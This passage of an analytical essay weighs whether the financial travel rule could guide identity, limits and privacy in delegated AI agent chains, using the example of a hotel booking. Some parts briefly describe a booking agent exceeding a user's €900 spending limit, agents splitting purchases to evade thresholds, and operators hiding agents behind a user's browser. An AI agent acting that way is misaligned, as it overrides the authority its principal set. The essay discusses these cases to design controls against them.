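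Anthropic responded mainly with better detection. It built tools to find coordinated activity across accounts, shared technical signs of abuse with other developers and cloud companies, and tightened checks on the types of accounts resellers exploited most often, such as education and startup accounts. The announcement reports no court case and no penalty beyond the loss of accounts.

### Controls and what they cost small operators

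A hotel or a model developer could borrow several controls from banking. Each of them depends to some extent on the intermediary's cooperation.

| Control | What the recipient gains | How a dishonest intermediary could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of nesting | Knows that the caller is acting for others | Say nothing |
| Limit on depth | Has fewer companies to trace | Start a new record in its own name |
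| Contractual duty to answer questions | Can find the principal when something goes wrong | Keep no records, or invent an answer |
| Monitoring by sub-user | Can spot and block one bad user without blocking the rest | Put several users under one label, or give one user several |

Disclosure takes the least effort of the controls and makes the others more useful. A travel company that has declared that it books for other assistants can't easily claim later that a stranger's booking was its own. A false declaration would also give the hotel a clear reason to end the relationship, while a company that stayed silent is harder to punish if the hotel never asked.

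Limiting the depth of a chain is less useful. A token can allow at most three handovers, for example, and a bank can forbid its customers to serve other banks. But the number of steps is a poor measure of risk, because five careful companies may be safer than one reseller that doesn't know its users. The limit also applies only to steps that someone has declared.

A duty to answer questions is closer to how correspondent banking works. The hotel wouldn't need to identify Maria for every booking, but the travel company would have to identify her if the hotel had good reason to ask. This requires accurate records and a deadline. The travel rule gives banks three business days to answer requests about domestic transfers. That would often be fast enough for a billing dispute but too slow to stop a fraudulent booking for tonight.

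Monitoring by sub-user can work faster. The travel company would attach a consistent label, not necessarily the customer's name, to each customer's requests. If requests under one label suddenly reserved every room in town, the hotel could block that customer and keep serving Maria. But none of these controls would have been enough against the proxy network Anthropic described, because its operators had lied to open their accounts. Comparing behaviour across accounts is the better defence against such deception.

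The main objection to this is that it favours large companies. A platform with millions of users can afford a compliance team, but two people running a good booking agent may struggle to label every user and answer questions within a deadline. Hotels might then decide to accept only a few large platforms. Banks have done something similar, called de-risking, by ending relationships with whole groups of customers instead of judging each one's risk. FATF considers this contrary to its recommendations and warns that it can exclude people, make payments less transparent and increase exposure to money laundering.

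Closing accounts can reduce transparency because customers who lose them often still need the service. They may look for another provider, and the companies willing to take them may ask fewer questions. Resold access to Claude shows a similar pattern, since some of the demand comes from a country where Anthropic won't sell directly. Refusing a group of customers can therefore push some of them into channels where nobody knows who they are. This doesn't mean that Anthropic should sell there, since it gives national security as its reason for refusing.

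Hotels could reduce the burden by asking more of operators only when more is at stake. A small operator could book refundable rooms after disclosing that it acts for others and promising to answer questions. If it wanted to reserve fifty rooms at once or charge corporate accounts, the hotel could also require a separate label for each customer.

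## Privacy costs and ways to disclose less

A separate label for each customer, a duty to answer a hotel's questions and a signed record of every handover make agents easier to hold to account. They also produce data about Maria that can harm her in different ways.

One harm is exposure, in which a single recipient learns a fact it doesn't need. A hotel that learns Maria would pay €900 has little reason to offer her the room at €820. Another is linking, which takes at least two recipients. Suppose a hotel has a record that she stayed near a cancer clinic, and a pharmacy has a record of what she bought the next day. Neither record reveals much alone, but if both contain the same identifier, anyone who combines them can guess her diagnosis. The third harm is accumulation, which can begin without any wrongdoing. Every company in the chain keeps a copy of her details for years, and a thief, a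 new owner or a curious employee may eventually use them for something else.

A measure that reduces one of these harms may not reduce the others. If the assistant leaves Maria's budget out of its message, the hotel can't see it, but an identifier in the message still lets the hotel and the pharmacy match their records. Giving each of them a different identifier prevents this matching, but the company that stores all the identifiers could still be breached.

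### What a request to an agent gives away

A bank transfer to the hotel shows who paid, how much and when. Maria's request to her assistant might contain far more:

> My mother has surgery at the university hospital on June 12. Find me a step-free hotel nearby for at most €900. I may have to cancel, and keep it off my work calendar.

| Part of the request | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Dates, step-free room, free cancellation | The hotel and the agents that search for it |
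| Close to the hospital | The travel agent, which chooses the hotel |
| At most €900 | Whoever checks the payment |
| Her mother's surgery | Her assistant, in case the date changes |
| Secrecy from her employer | Her assistant |

A careful assistant would send each agent only what that agent needs. If the assistant forwarded the whole paragraph, the travel agent, the booking agent and possibly the hotel would learn about her mother's operation.

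Accountability measures can make this worse. The HDP protocol, for example, carries the principal's instruction verbatim so that a recipient can compare it with the request. The signed record that protects Maria's €900 limit would then also reveal the surgery to the hotel. She could avoid this by signing the limit separately from her reasons.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives a similar example in which a passenger asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the passenger to a job interview without their current employer finding out. Tracking the passenger's browsing would reveal only visits to some airline websites, but the instruction reveals the purpose of the trip, the budget and the wish to keep the interview from the employer, even though no company involved needs all of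 this information.

Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, wrote this essay after the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The meeting included a session on delegation tracing, which the IETF had declined to hold four months earlier. Flanagan's main worry in the essay is linking. A service can recognise software as an agent without identifying its user, but the data that makes the agent trustworthy may identify the user anyway. If Maria's assistant uses its own signing key everywhere, services can track her with the key as well as they could with a cookie. An operator that signs for all its customers with one key avoids this, but then the hotel can't tell Maria from a customer who never turns up.

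Whether the hotel needs to identify anyone depends on why it is asking. Flanagan lists several reasons, including assigning liability, improving service and keeping out malicious requests. The hotel can limit traffic just by counting the requests from each operator, but to recover €250 it needs a company it can bill. Flanagan also points out that agents threaten businesses that depend on customers seeing advertisements and upgrades, so some requests for identity may have more to do with marketing than with safety.

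Even the fact that someone uses an agent can be sensitive. Some people use one because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and a visible "agent" label on all their requests could hint at the disability.

### Personal data in x402 payments

Agents can also leak personal data that nobody asked for. Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, examined the text that accompanies payments over the x402 protocol. The transfer on the blockchain doesn't name anyone, but the request around it has three text fields. For a deposit on Maria's room, they might contain:

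```
resource_url:  hotel.example/bookings/maria-fernandez/deposit
description:   Deposit for step-free room, June 12 to 14
reason:        guest=maria@example.com
```

The server that charges the agent and the facilitator that submits the payment both receive these fields in plain text before any money moves. The protocol doesn't restrict what the fields contain or require anyone to delete them. According to Stantchev, the companies running the server and the facilitator typically have no data processing agreement with the agent's operator. The EU's GDPR limits the processing of personal data to what its purpose requires, and settling a small payment rarely requires an email address.

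Stantchev built a filter that checks the three fields before the payment leaves and replaces any personal data it finds with a placeholder. If the check itself fails, the filter blocks the payment. No labelled collection of real x402 requests existed, so Stantchev generated 2,000 artificial ones for uses such as medical records, financial data and access to AI models. They contained 875 labelled items of personal data. Stantchev tested the filter in 42 configurations, which varied the detection method, the types of data and the confidence threshold for flagging an item.

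| | Pattern matching | With software that recognises names |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, bank accounts, card numbers and US Social Security numbers found | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers found | 78.1% | 96.9% |
| Names found | 0% | 55.1% |
| All items found (recall) | 62.5% | 83.4% |
| Flagged items that were personal data (precision) | 100% | 97.2% |
| Time within which 99% of checks finished | 0.02 ms | 5.73 ms |

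The recommended configuration, on the right, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.898 out of 1. The delay is well below the 50 milliseconds Stantchev allowed.

Judging by the percentages, the filter missed about 145 items, all but one of them names. Software recognises a name partly from the sentence around it, so it can miss "maria-fernandez" in the middle of a web address, where there is no surrounding sentence and the name has no capital letters. The filter also had trouble with shortened and reversed names, such as "J.Smith".

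It is hard to predict how well the filter would work on real payments. Stantchev deliberately included difficult forms of names, which lowers the score. But the data was all in English, and none of it came from someone trying to evade the filter. A detection also counted as correct if it overlapped any part of an item, so a filter that caught "Maria" but missed "Fernandez" would have passed.

Even with a perfect score, the filter would leave a bigger gap, because it detects only identifiers and not revealing circumstances. Every configuration would let through "step-free room near the university hospital". The filter also can't remove the payer's wallet address, which links all payments from the same wallet on a public blockchain. Companies have this problem too. GLEIF points out that the pattern of a firm's payments can reveal its suppliers and prices, or show that a bank is investigating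 someone.

### Data protection under the travel rule

The travel rule's fixed list of fields makes messages easier to process and limits how much personal information they disclose, so Maria's bank never has to explain why she is travelling. FATF also tries to keep the data proportionate by requiring less for small payments and allowing substitutes such as a year of birth.

Disclosing an extra field can sometimes help the customer. Respondents to FATF's consultations in 2024 and 2025 said that a date of birth helps banks distinguish a customer from a sanctioned person with a similar name. The bank then stops fewer legitimate payments and has less reason to look into the customer's affairs.

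But FATF also lists official identifiers, account numbers, addresses and dates of birth as the kinds of data that are most dangerous if stolen. Apart from Maria's name, that is nearly everything the rule requires her bank to send. Every bank in the chain therefore holds data that could help a thief start impersonating her. FATF recommends stronger encryption, tighter access controls and logs of who has viewed the data.

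The banks don't ask for Maria's consent. FATF's draft guidance tells countries to establish a legal basis for the processing in their own laws, since a money launderer would refuse permission. The European Union's Transfer of Funds Regulation (2023) prohibits banks from processing the data they collect under it for commercial purposes, such as selling Maria travel insurance. It also requires payment companies to give new clients the privacy information that the GDPR prescribes.

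Retention is harder to reconcile with privacy, because FATF's standard requires institutions to keep data for at least five years, while data protection law mostly limits how long they can keep it. Under the draft guidance, institutions should set specific retention periods and keep personal data no longer than necessary, but there is no common upper limit. They should also correct errors that customers find. Maria can ask her own bank to fix a wrong address, but she has no relationship with the bank in New York and may not know that it has a copy.

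Conflicts between countries' laws are even harder to resolve. Many laws restrict sending personal data to places with weaker protection, and some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. A bank can sometimes rely on an official finding that the destination protects data adequately, or on a contract with the receiving bank. FATF also wants countries to declare in law that travel rule transfers serve the public interest, which some privacy laws accept as grounds for an exception.

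The required fields are the same wherever the money goes. If the destination has weak privacy law, FATF tells the sending bank to send nothing beyond those fields, restrict use of the data by contract and log who received what. A contract gives Maria's bank a claim against the other bank if it misuses her details, but it can't stop the government there from demanding them.

European data protection authorities have accepted the purpose of the rule. In 2013 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises the EU on new laws, called payment transparency a legitimate aim, according to the European Parliament's *Information accompanying transfers of funds*. The EDPS (2021) welcomed the objectives of the package that contained the current regulation.

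Amendments that went further than the travel rule met more resistance. They would have let private companies share data about "suspicious transactions" and customer checks with one another. The board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities objected, expressing serious concerns about whether this was lawful and necessary (EDPB, 2023). Under the travel rule, Maria's details go to the banks that handle her payment, but the amendments could have let one bank share a mistaken suspicion about her with other banks.

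The balance between payment transparency and privacy is still under discussion. During the latest revision of FATF Recommendation 16, German banks asked for more weight on data protection and efficient payments (GBIC, *FATF consultation on revisions to Recommendation 16 (Payment Transparency)*). In its 2026 consultation on the draft guidance, FATF asked how institutions could comply with both the travel rule and privacy law (A&O Shearman, *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency*).

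### People who can't prove who they are

Strict identity checks also exclude people who lack documents. FATF cites a UNICEF estimate that 150 million children under five have no birth registration and that over 50 million more are registered but lack a certificate. Many of them will have trouble proving their date of birth as adults.

The draft guidance distinguishes between customers who have no formal address and those who have one but can't document it. A bank can accept a sworn declaration, a village registry or confirmation from a community representative for either group, and can use SIM card records, a biometric database or the location of the customer's phone as supporting evidence. These options keep people in the financial system, but some are more intrusive than a utility bill. A customer without papers may have to give the bank fingerprints or location data that a wealthier customer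 doesn't have to provide.

Permission to use an alternative also doesn't guarantee that other banks will accept it. The British security think tank RUSI's commentary *Getting the Financial Action Task Force’s Travel Rule Right* (2026) warned that some countries might respond to alternative identifiers with tougher checks, which could push banks to drop those customers. FATF's draft, published later, says a beneficiary institution shouldn't systematically decline payments just because the sender's bank verified an address in another way. That addresses part of the concern, but the guidance isn't binding.

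Privacy rules can exclude people too. RUSI notes that recipients of data from places with laws like the GDPR must protect it to an equivalent standard, which microfinance lenders and rural banks may not have the systems to do. A large bank might then avoid sending them payments. RUSI suggests letting payment schemes do some of the checking in advance, so that small institutions have less to handle.

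A hotel could repeat these mistakes by refusing any agent whose principal has no verified digital identity. Some guests without one could still pay in advance and show a passport at the desk. This would most hurt people who depend on an assistant because they can't use the hotel's website.

### Five ways to handle Maria's identity

The hotel could receive Maria's full identity, or something that protects her privacy better but still lets the hotel act if the booking goes wrong.

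| Design | What the hotel sees | Can two hotels link her bookings? | How an investigator finds her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full identity in every message | Her name and details | Yes | Asks any company in the chain |
| Identity held by the first company | A reference number | If the number stays the same | Asks the first company |
| Opaque label at each handover | A chain of labels | If the labels stay the same | Asks each company in turn |
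| Identity encrypted for an authority | Text it can't read | If the encrypted text stays the same | Asks whoever holds the key |
| Selective disclosure or zero-knowledge proof | Chosen facts, or proof that a statement is true | Depends on the method | Can't, unless another design is added |

These answers cover only the identity data. Two hotels can still link Maria's bookings if both have her card number or email address.

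#### Full identity in every message

This design makes investigations easiest because any of the companies can identify Maria, even if the others have closed or refuse to answer. But she has to trust all of them, including companies she has never heard of, and her details are only as safe as the least careful company keeps them. The hotel also has to trust whoever verified her name.

Disclosing Maria's full identity to the hotel does little to help her withdraw permission. The hotel knows whose permission it has, but it must still receive a message or check a list to learn that she has cancelled it.

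#### Identity held by the first company

The operator of Maria's assistant could keep her details and give the hotel only a reference number. Domestic bank transfers can work this way, and the sender's bank then releases the details within three business days of a request.

This then relies mostly on one company, the operator, to verify Maria, keep good records, answer proper requests and refuse improper ones. The operator also knows about all her bookings, so a breach there would reveal more about her than a breach at any hotel. If it goes out of business, the reference number may no longer be traceable to her.

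The operator withdraws permission by marking the number as cancelled. If the hotel has to ask the operator about the number each time, the operator learns when and where Maria's permission is being used. Publishing a list of cancelled numbers avoids this, because the hotel can download the whole list without revealing which number it is checking. Investigators abroad may face longer delays, since the operator may insist on a request through its own country's authorities.

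#### An opaque label at each handover

Alan Karp, a computer scientist, proposed a design that doesn't need one company to know everything. Karp set it out in an April 2026 exchange on a W3C mailing list, which Dalugoda (2026), the developer of HDP, quotes in a reply. Each party gives the next one an opaque identifier, meaning a label that reveals nothing by itself. In Maria's case, it might work like this:

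```
The hotel sees:           p-81 > t-40 > b-17

The assistant knows:      p-81 is Maria; t-40 is the travel agent
The travel agent knows:   t-40 is itself; b-17 is the booking agent
```

Karp accepts that a recipient may need only proof of authority to decide whether to honour a request. The labels make it possible to withdraw authority in the middle of the chain. If the travel agent finds the booking agent unreliable, it can cancel b-17 and give the job to someone else without Maria having to start again. The hotel has to check for cancelled labels, but it doesn't have to know whom they refer to.

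Each party holds the next one in the chain responsible, starting with Maria and her assistant's operator, then that operator and the travel agent's operator. If the hotel needs to find Maria, it starts with the booking agent that called it and works backwards. This spreads trust across the chain, and neither the hotel nor the later agents learn her name. However, a single company with missing records can end the investigation.

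A participant signing as Morrow objected that an agent can change between receiving a permission and using it, for example if its operator upgrades the model. Morrow suggested recording the agent's state when it receives the permission and checking it again when the agent acts. Karp replied that people change too, for instance after a sleepless night, and that trust belongs to the human who gave the agent its task. Dalugoda agreed about trust, but said that HDP logs the agent's observed state at each step and also uses opaque identifiers.

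That log could undo some of the privacy, because a detailed description of an agent's state might distinguish Maria's assistant from every other one, much as a browser's settings can identify its user. The label also hides only her name, so if the record still includes her sentence about the surgery, a hotel near the hospital may still be able to work out who she is.

#### Identity encrypted for an authority

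Maria's details could accompany the request in encrypted form, with only an authority holding the key. The agents and the hotel would pass on text they couldn't read. This is sometimes called escrowed identity. Police wouldn't have to trace the chain, because one company's copy would be enough to identify her.

Maria has to trust the authority not to misuse or lose its key, since anyone who stole the key could open every record encrypted with it. Dividing the key among several organisations reduces this risk but slows urgent requests. The parties would also have to agree which country's authority holds the key when Maria is in Ireland and the hotel is in Mexico. Until they do, the design may work best within one country.

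The hotel can't tell whether the encrypted text contains Maria's details or nonsense. It also can't use the details itself to warn her about overbooking, and it needs a separate way to learn that she has withdrawn permission.

GLEIF describes a related design from zERC20, a system that hides who sent a token to whom on a public blockchain. In a planned release, zERC20's operator would give investigators a "view key" for one account if they made a legally binding request, without needing the holder's consent. Other accounts would stay confidential. But the key would show the account's entire incoming and outgoing history, so an investigation of a single hotel deposit would also expose every other payment Maria had made from that account. The operator would also decide whether a request was valid.

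Curvy, another system in GLEIF's paper, uses a new account for each incoming transfer so that outsiders can't link the transfers. Each operator can view its own transactions and show particular facts to particular parties. People from both projects contributed to the paper, which describes how the systems are supposed to work but doesn't test them.

#### Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs

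With selective disclosure, Maria proves some facts from a credential without revealing the rest. One common method works as follows:

1. A company that has checked her passport lists facts about her, such as her name, her date of birth and that she is over 18. It combines each fact with its own random number and computes a digest of the result.
2. The company signs the list of digests and gives Maria the facts and the random numbers.
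3. Her assistant sends the hotel the signed list, the fact "over 18" and that fact's random number.
4. The hotel computes the digest again and confirms that it is on the list.

The hotel can't read the other digests. Without the random numbers, it could find her date of birth by computing the digest of every possible date.

However, the signed list is the same every time Maria uses it, so two hotels could recognise her by comparing lists. The issuer can prevent this by giving her several single-use credentials, each with different random numbers. If the issuer and the hotels cooperate, they can still identify her from the issuer's records.

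A zero-knowledge proof reveals less. It convinces the hotel that a statement is true without showing the data that makes it true. Suppose a company has signed Maria's name together with her spending limit L. To book a room at €820, her assistant would prove this statement:

There are a name, a limit L and a signature σ such that

Verify(pk, σ, (name, L)) = true and L ≥ 820

pk is the company's public key, and Verify is the standard signature check. The hotel learns that the company signed a limit of at least €820 for someone. It doesn't receive her name, the exact limit or the signature, so it can't use the signature to recognise her next time.

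Repeated questions can still reveal the limit. If the hotel asks for proof that L is at least €850, then €900, then €901, and only the last proof fails, the hotel learns that L is €900. The assistant should therefore prove only that Maria can afford a firm offer, and refuse to let the hotel try one price after another.

Both methods require the hotel to trust the issuer. If the issuer never checked Maria's passport, its claims about her may be wrong even when the proof is valid. Maria also has more privacy if many people use the same issuer, because a proof from a company with twelve customers shows that she is one of those twelve.

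Withdrawing permission is awkward because the hotel never sees the credential and so can't look it up. The issuer can make credentials expire quickly, or the assistant can also prove that the credential isn't on the current list of cancelled ones. An investigator who receives only the proof has no name to follow up. The assistant could solve this by attaching Maria's encrypted name and proving that it is the name the issuer signed. That would also assure the hotel that the encrypted text wasn't nonsense, but it would again require an authority that holds the decryption key.

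### How much the recipient should see

GLEIF argues that privacy and compliance conflict only if people assume that verifying a transaction requires seeing it. This is right when the recipient knows exactly what it has to check. For example, if the hotel only has to check that Maria is over 18, it can accept a proof of that instead of her date of birth.

Detecting abuse is different, because the recipient often doesn't know in advance what to look for. In the earlier case of someone who reserves every room in town through several booking services, each booking could come with valid proof of authority and a new label. Only someone who can link the bookings will notice the scheme, and the labels are meant to prevent that. Release on request doesn't help either, because nobody has a reason to make a request.

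People who fight financial crime make a similar case for sharing more information. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which reports the findings of an October summit in Vilnius, concludes that financial institutions withhold information because they think the law forbids sharing it, although the law often allows more than they assume. National agencies also receive reports that they can't match across borders. Criminals can move money within minutes through instant payments and stablecoins, so there may be nothing left to freeze by the time the first bank answers a request.

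But the same summit found that nobody measures how much crime the existing system prevents, so the case for collecting more data is weak. Determined criminals can use stolen identities or front companies, so much of the additional data would describe people like Maria. A breach would also do lasting damage, because she can replace a stolen card but not her date of birth.

For an ordinary refundable room, the hotel could manage with proof of Maria's authority, a new label and an operator that has to identify her by a deadline if something goes wrong. It needs her name when she checks in, but the agents in between may never need it. For larger or riskier bookings, it could ask for a label that stays the same at that hotel but differs everywhere else. The assistant could compute one from a secret that only it knows:

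label = HMAC(secret, hotel's name)

The hotel would then recognise a customer who had failed to turn up three times, and no other hotel could use the label to follow that customer. It would also catch someone who reserved fifty of its rooms through one assistant, but not someone who reserved five rooms at each of ten hotels, unless the hotels had a way to compare customers. That would also let them track Maria.

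## Whether the travel rule is a sound template for agents

A hotel can decide how much to ask about Maria, but it can't make the companies between them pass anything on. For payments, the travel rule legally requires intermediaries to pass on information about the sender. No regulator or standards body appears to have formally proposed an equivalent for AI agents.

The nearest suggestion is in *SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents that buy and pay for things. It argues that financial law implies "Travel Rule style provenance exchange" when one agent sends money to another. That would cover payments between Maria's agents but not their requests for a room. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes more broadly that agents disclose their principals and purpose, and that platforms disclose how they treat agents. This concerns an agent and the platform it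 contacts, whereas the travel rule also puts duties on every intermediary.

Nobody seems to have set out the full case for extending those duties to agents, so this version is my own reconstruction:

1. Recipients need information about the originator to prevent or repair harm.
2. Intermediaries will lose it unless they have a duty to keep it.
3. Some company at the start of the chain can verify the originator.
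4. Somebody can identify and supervise the intermediaries.
5. The information fits a short, fixed form.
6. The benefits exceed the costs.

A rule for all agents is justified only if every premise holds generally. If some hold only for certain tasks or companies, the premises may still support a narrower rule.

### Does the hotel need to know about Maria?

Shops sell to strangers every day, and a hotel with a valid payment and an operator it can bill rarely needs to know who wanted the room. Knowing Maria's name also wouldn't have stopped the €1,150 booking, because the missing fact was her €900 limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank, too, may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

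But the operator isn't always enough. It may have gone out of business or may blame another company in the chain, and then Maria is the only other person who knows what she asked for. A guest the hotel has banned for fraud could also come back through a different operator.

Stopping the banned guest requires an identity that stays the same across operators, which also makes tracking possible. For most bookings, the hotel needs only evidence of what Maria allowed and a dependable way to reach her if something goes wrong. The premise is therefore sound, but it only weakly supports sending her name.

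### Would intermediaries keep the information anyway?

Google and the card networks are building ways to prove what a customer authorised, without a travel rule for agents requiring them to. Merchants that lose money on disputed purchases have a good reason to demand such proof, so a rule requiring it might be unnecessary.

The existing schemes, though, mostly stop working when a second agent joins the chain, and the companies in the middle have reasons to leave out Maria's name. A booking company that names her lets the hotel try to win her business directly next time. An agent that identifies itself as software may also be blocked.

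Some of the loss occurs simply because existing identity systems, according to a draft Beyer submitted to the IETF, keep no durable record of the person who authorised an agent and don't preserve an agent's history as it moves between platforms. Requiring companies to pass on this information isn't useful until there are fields to hold it. Cover payments had the same problem until Swift added the missing fields in 2009.

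I think the premise is probably right for companies that have never dealt with each other, although nobody has measured how often agents drop the originator's identity. A common format for that information has to come before a duty to pass it on. The duty also needs enforcement, which most countries with a travel rule for crypto have not yet attempted.

### Who could vouch for her?

Maria's bank checked her documents when she opened her account. Her assistant's operator may know only an email address and a card number, and if she runs the assistant on her own laptop, there is no operator to check anything.

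The operator doesn't have to do the checking itself. UK and EU rules require payment companies to authenticate a customer with at least two independent elements, such as a PIN and a fingerprint. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, suggests giving the agent a short-lived token showing that the customer has passed this check. With such a token, Maria's bank could vouch for her when she uses an assistant on her laptop. Freshfields adds that none of the current rules explicitly covers authentication started by software, so companies may need to ask their regulators first.

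GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, often briefly, and warns that systems requiring a new outside credential at every step may work poorly. The travel rule avoids this problem by having the first institution verify the originator once, and an agent rule could do the same.

However, a bank transfer begins with an exact instruction, so verifying Maria and recording what she wants are nearly the same job. An assistant has to interpret her request, such as by working out what "next Friday" means. The company at the start of the chain would need to verify her identity and also confirm her limits with her, or it would be vouching for its software's guess. With that addition, the premise holds for anyone who has a bank, employer or digital identity provider willing to vouch for them.

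### Licensed banks and unlicensed agents

The premise about supervision is the weakest of the six, because anyone can run an agent, whereas a bank needs a licence and has a supervisor that can inspect, fine or close it.

*SoK* proposes that whoever deploys an agent prove their legal identity once, and that the company running the infrastructure monitor for money laundering. The agent would have no duties, since no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions. This could work for companies that move virtual assets for their customers, because FATF's standards already cover them, but it wouldn't apply to a company that only books hotels. And if a travel company deployed the agent, the verified identity would be the travel company's, so the hotel still wouldn't know about Maria.

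Another possibility is to supervise the recipient. A bank could refuse any agent whose operator it can't identify, and the bank's regulator could check that it does. Hotels have no comparable regulator, but a card network could require the same of them by contract. Merchants already accept a network's rules to take cards, and the network can expel those that break them.

None of this helps with agents that declare nothing, and an operator that wants to avoid the duty could have its agent use Maria's browser instead. So the premise holds within networks that can exclude their members, but fails on the open internet.

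### A payment has one amount, but a task can branch

The travel rule works with a handful of fields because a payment has one amount and one beneficiary, and neither should change on the way. No fixed form could describe every task that agents divide and revise as they work. Maria's request for a weekend away, for example, becomes bookings for a hotel, a train and a restaurant, each with part of the budget, and the assistant may change the dates if the trains are full.

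The same format could identify who is responsible across many kinds of task, because that information changes much less than the task does. A label for Maria, the company that can identify her, an expiry time and a place to check for cancellation would fit either a hotel booking or a grocery order. Her limits, such as dates and price for a hotel, could go into a separate part designed for each industry.

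This is already happening for financial assets. *ERC-8226* (Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets a verified principal give an agent authority with limits on scope, time and money. A regulated asset, or the principal's own account, then checks that authority each time the agent acts. Software can easily check an amount of money against a limit, but it can't reliably check whether a booking meets a request for "a quiet hotel". Loosemore doesn't know whether an approach that works for payments will also work for benefits, health and housing. The premise is therefore only sometimes right about authority, though it is right about identity.

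### When would it be worth the cost?

Nobody has isolated the travel rule's own effect on crime, so its record in banking can't settle whether a version for agents would be worthwhile. A rough calculation can at least show what the answer depends on. For each request:

net benefit = p × L × s − c

Here p is the chance that the request causes a loss, L is the size of the loss, s is the share of that loss the information would save, and c is the cost of verifying, sending and storing the information.

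As a made-up example, suppose one booking in 200 goes wrong, the average loss is €250, and having the information saves half of it. The benefit is 0.005 × €250 × 0.5, or about 63 cents per booking. An identity check that costs €2 isn't worth it for one booking, but if Maria makes ten bookings after a single check, it costs 20 cents per booking. For a question about breakfast hours, L is close to zero and almost any cost is too high.

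The privacy part of c is hard to put in euros, and c would be higher for a small operator than for a large platform. This premise probably holds for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, but I don't see how it could hold for everything agents do.

The general argument therefore fails, mainly because nobody can supervise every operator and most requests don't justify the burden. The premises support a narrower duty for consequential actions where a regulator or network can already hold the companies accountable.

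### Carrying limits as well as identity

Even a narrow duty can't simply copy the travel rule, which requires the originator's identity to be passed along but not the limits of what she authorized. Maria's bank checks that she approved a payment of €900 before sending it, and the banks after it have no choice about the amount. Her agents choose the room and the price later, so somebody has to check at that point that their choices are within what she authorized.

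StableClarity (2026), the website of an agent identity project, argues that a credential should specify how much an agent may spend and on what. In its example, an agent allowed to buy $50 of data services a day shouldn't be able to make a $10,000 trade. The site is promoting its own project, but the point is sound.

As in AP2, Maria's card provider can enforce the limit without telling the hotel. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), suggests a compatible design in which an AI system works out what the customer wants and plans the purchase, separate software with fixed rules authorises the payment, and another layer settles it. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so Davidovic and Tourpe want a check between the model's decision and an irreversible payment. An agent rule should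 likewise require the limit to reach whoever can enforce it, in a form that no language model has to interpret.

### Companies that carry the message and change it

FATF's exemption for messaging providers such as Swift would be harder to apply to agents, because many of the things an agent may depend on can influence what happens to Maria's task. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists dependencies such as a language model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, any of which may use systems that third parties control.

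A marketplace that receives her request, rewrites it and picks one of twelve booking agents might call itself a messaging service, but the €900 could easily go missing there. I would give an intermediary's duties to any company that rewords the task or chooses who receives it next, and exempt a company that only delivers the message unchanged.

Under this test, the developer of the booking agent's model would usually fall outside the rule, even though its model may have misread the limit. The agent's operator chose the model and can seek compensation under its contract with the developer. The operator should log which version it used, or neither company will be able to tell whether the model was at fault.

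### What each part of the rule would become

No regulator has published a translation like this one, which follows from the differences above.

| Part of the travel rule | In payments | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Ordering, intermediary and beneficiary institutions | A company that vouches for the principal, operators that pass the task on, and the recipient |
| Fixed fields | Names, account numbers, addresses and so on | A label for the principal, who can identify her, an expiry time and where to check for cancellation; limits in a separate part |
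| Threshold | At most $1,000 or €1,000 | How much harm the action could do and how easily someone could undo it |
| Unaltered transmission | All required information | The signed part; agents may reword the rest |
| Risk-based refusal | Execute, suspend or reject | The same choices, plus asking the principal to confirm |
| Phased adoption | Country by country | One industry or network at a time |

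The travel rule's roles are the easiest part to apply to agents, although one company may play two of them. The requirement to pass information on unaltered can also work, but only because a signature can protect part of a message. An agent has to write new instructions to do its job, so a rule against changing anything would forbid delegation.

The threshold needs the most work. Price is a poor guide to harm, since the false tip to the Philadelphia police cost nothing to send. An agent can also split a large purchase into fifty small ones in seconds. *SoK* therefore lists monitoring of cumulative exposure as something financial rules require in practice. A hotel can add up one customer's bookings if they carry the same label, but it can't see what that customer does elsewhere.

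Hotels could also abuse the power to refuse. A hotel that wants guests to visit its own website, where it can sell them upgrades, might reject every agent and call it a safety measure. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* would allow restrictions only when a platform can point to actual or reasonably expected harm.

Phasing the rule in by country would recreate the sunrise problem, because agents cross borders even more easily than payments do. A card network could introduce the same requirement for all its members at once, but national rules could still conflict. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency requirements may violate China's rules on labelling AI-generated content.

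### The rule applied to a booking and a question

Suppose Maria approves one room for June 12 to 14 at no more than €900. Her assistant's operator has verified her through her bank, and gives the limit to her card provider. The hotel would eventually receive this:

```
Signed by the assistant's operator, passed on unaltered
  Principal:      p-81
  Identified by:  the assistant's operator
  Task:           one hotel room, June 12 to 14
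  Price limit:    held by the card provider
  Expires:        tomorrow at 14:00
  Cancellation:   address for checking p-81

Added at each handover
  Assistant's operator to travel agent's operator     [signature]
  Travel agent's operator to booking agent's operator [signature]
```

The hotel checks the signatures and dates, and confirms that the card network recognises the booking agent's operator. When the booking agent tries to pay €1,150, the card provider refuses because the price exceeds Maria's limit. The agent can then look for a cheaper room or ask her for more money.

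If the booking company pays from its own account instead, the hotel gets its €1,150 and the company has to recover the money through the chain. Maria can show that she allowed only €900. If the hotel has overbooked, it sends a message to the assistant's operator, which forwards it to her. The operator would reveal her name only for a specific reason, such as a fraud investigation, and would then have to do so by a deadline.

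This wouldn't catch a company that starts a new record in its own name, as in a nested relationship. It would also need new technical work, because AP2 doesn't yet specify how one agent passes its permission to another.

Now suppose that before booking anything, the assistant asks 40 hotels whether they have a step-free room on June 12. The hotels can answer without a label, a signature or a promise from the operator. If a hotel receives too many questions, it can limit how many it accepts from each network address. I would even discourage hotels from asking who wants to know, since Maria hasn't asked them for anything that could cause a loss.

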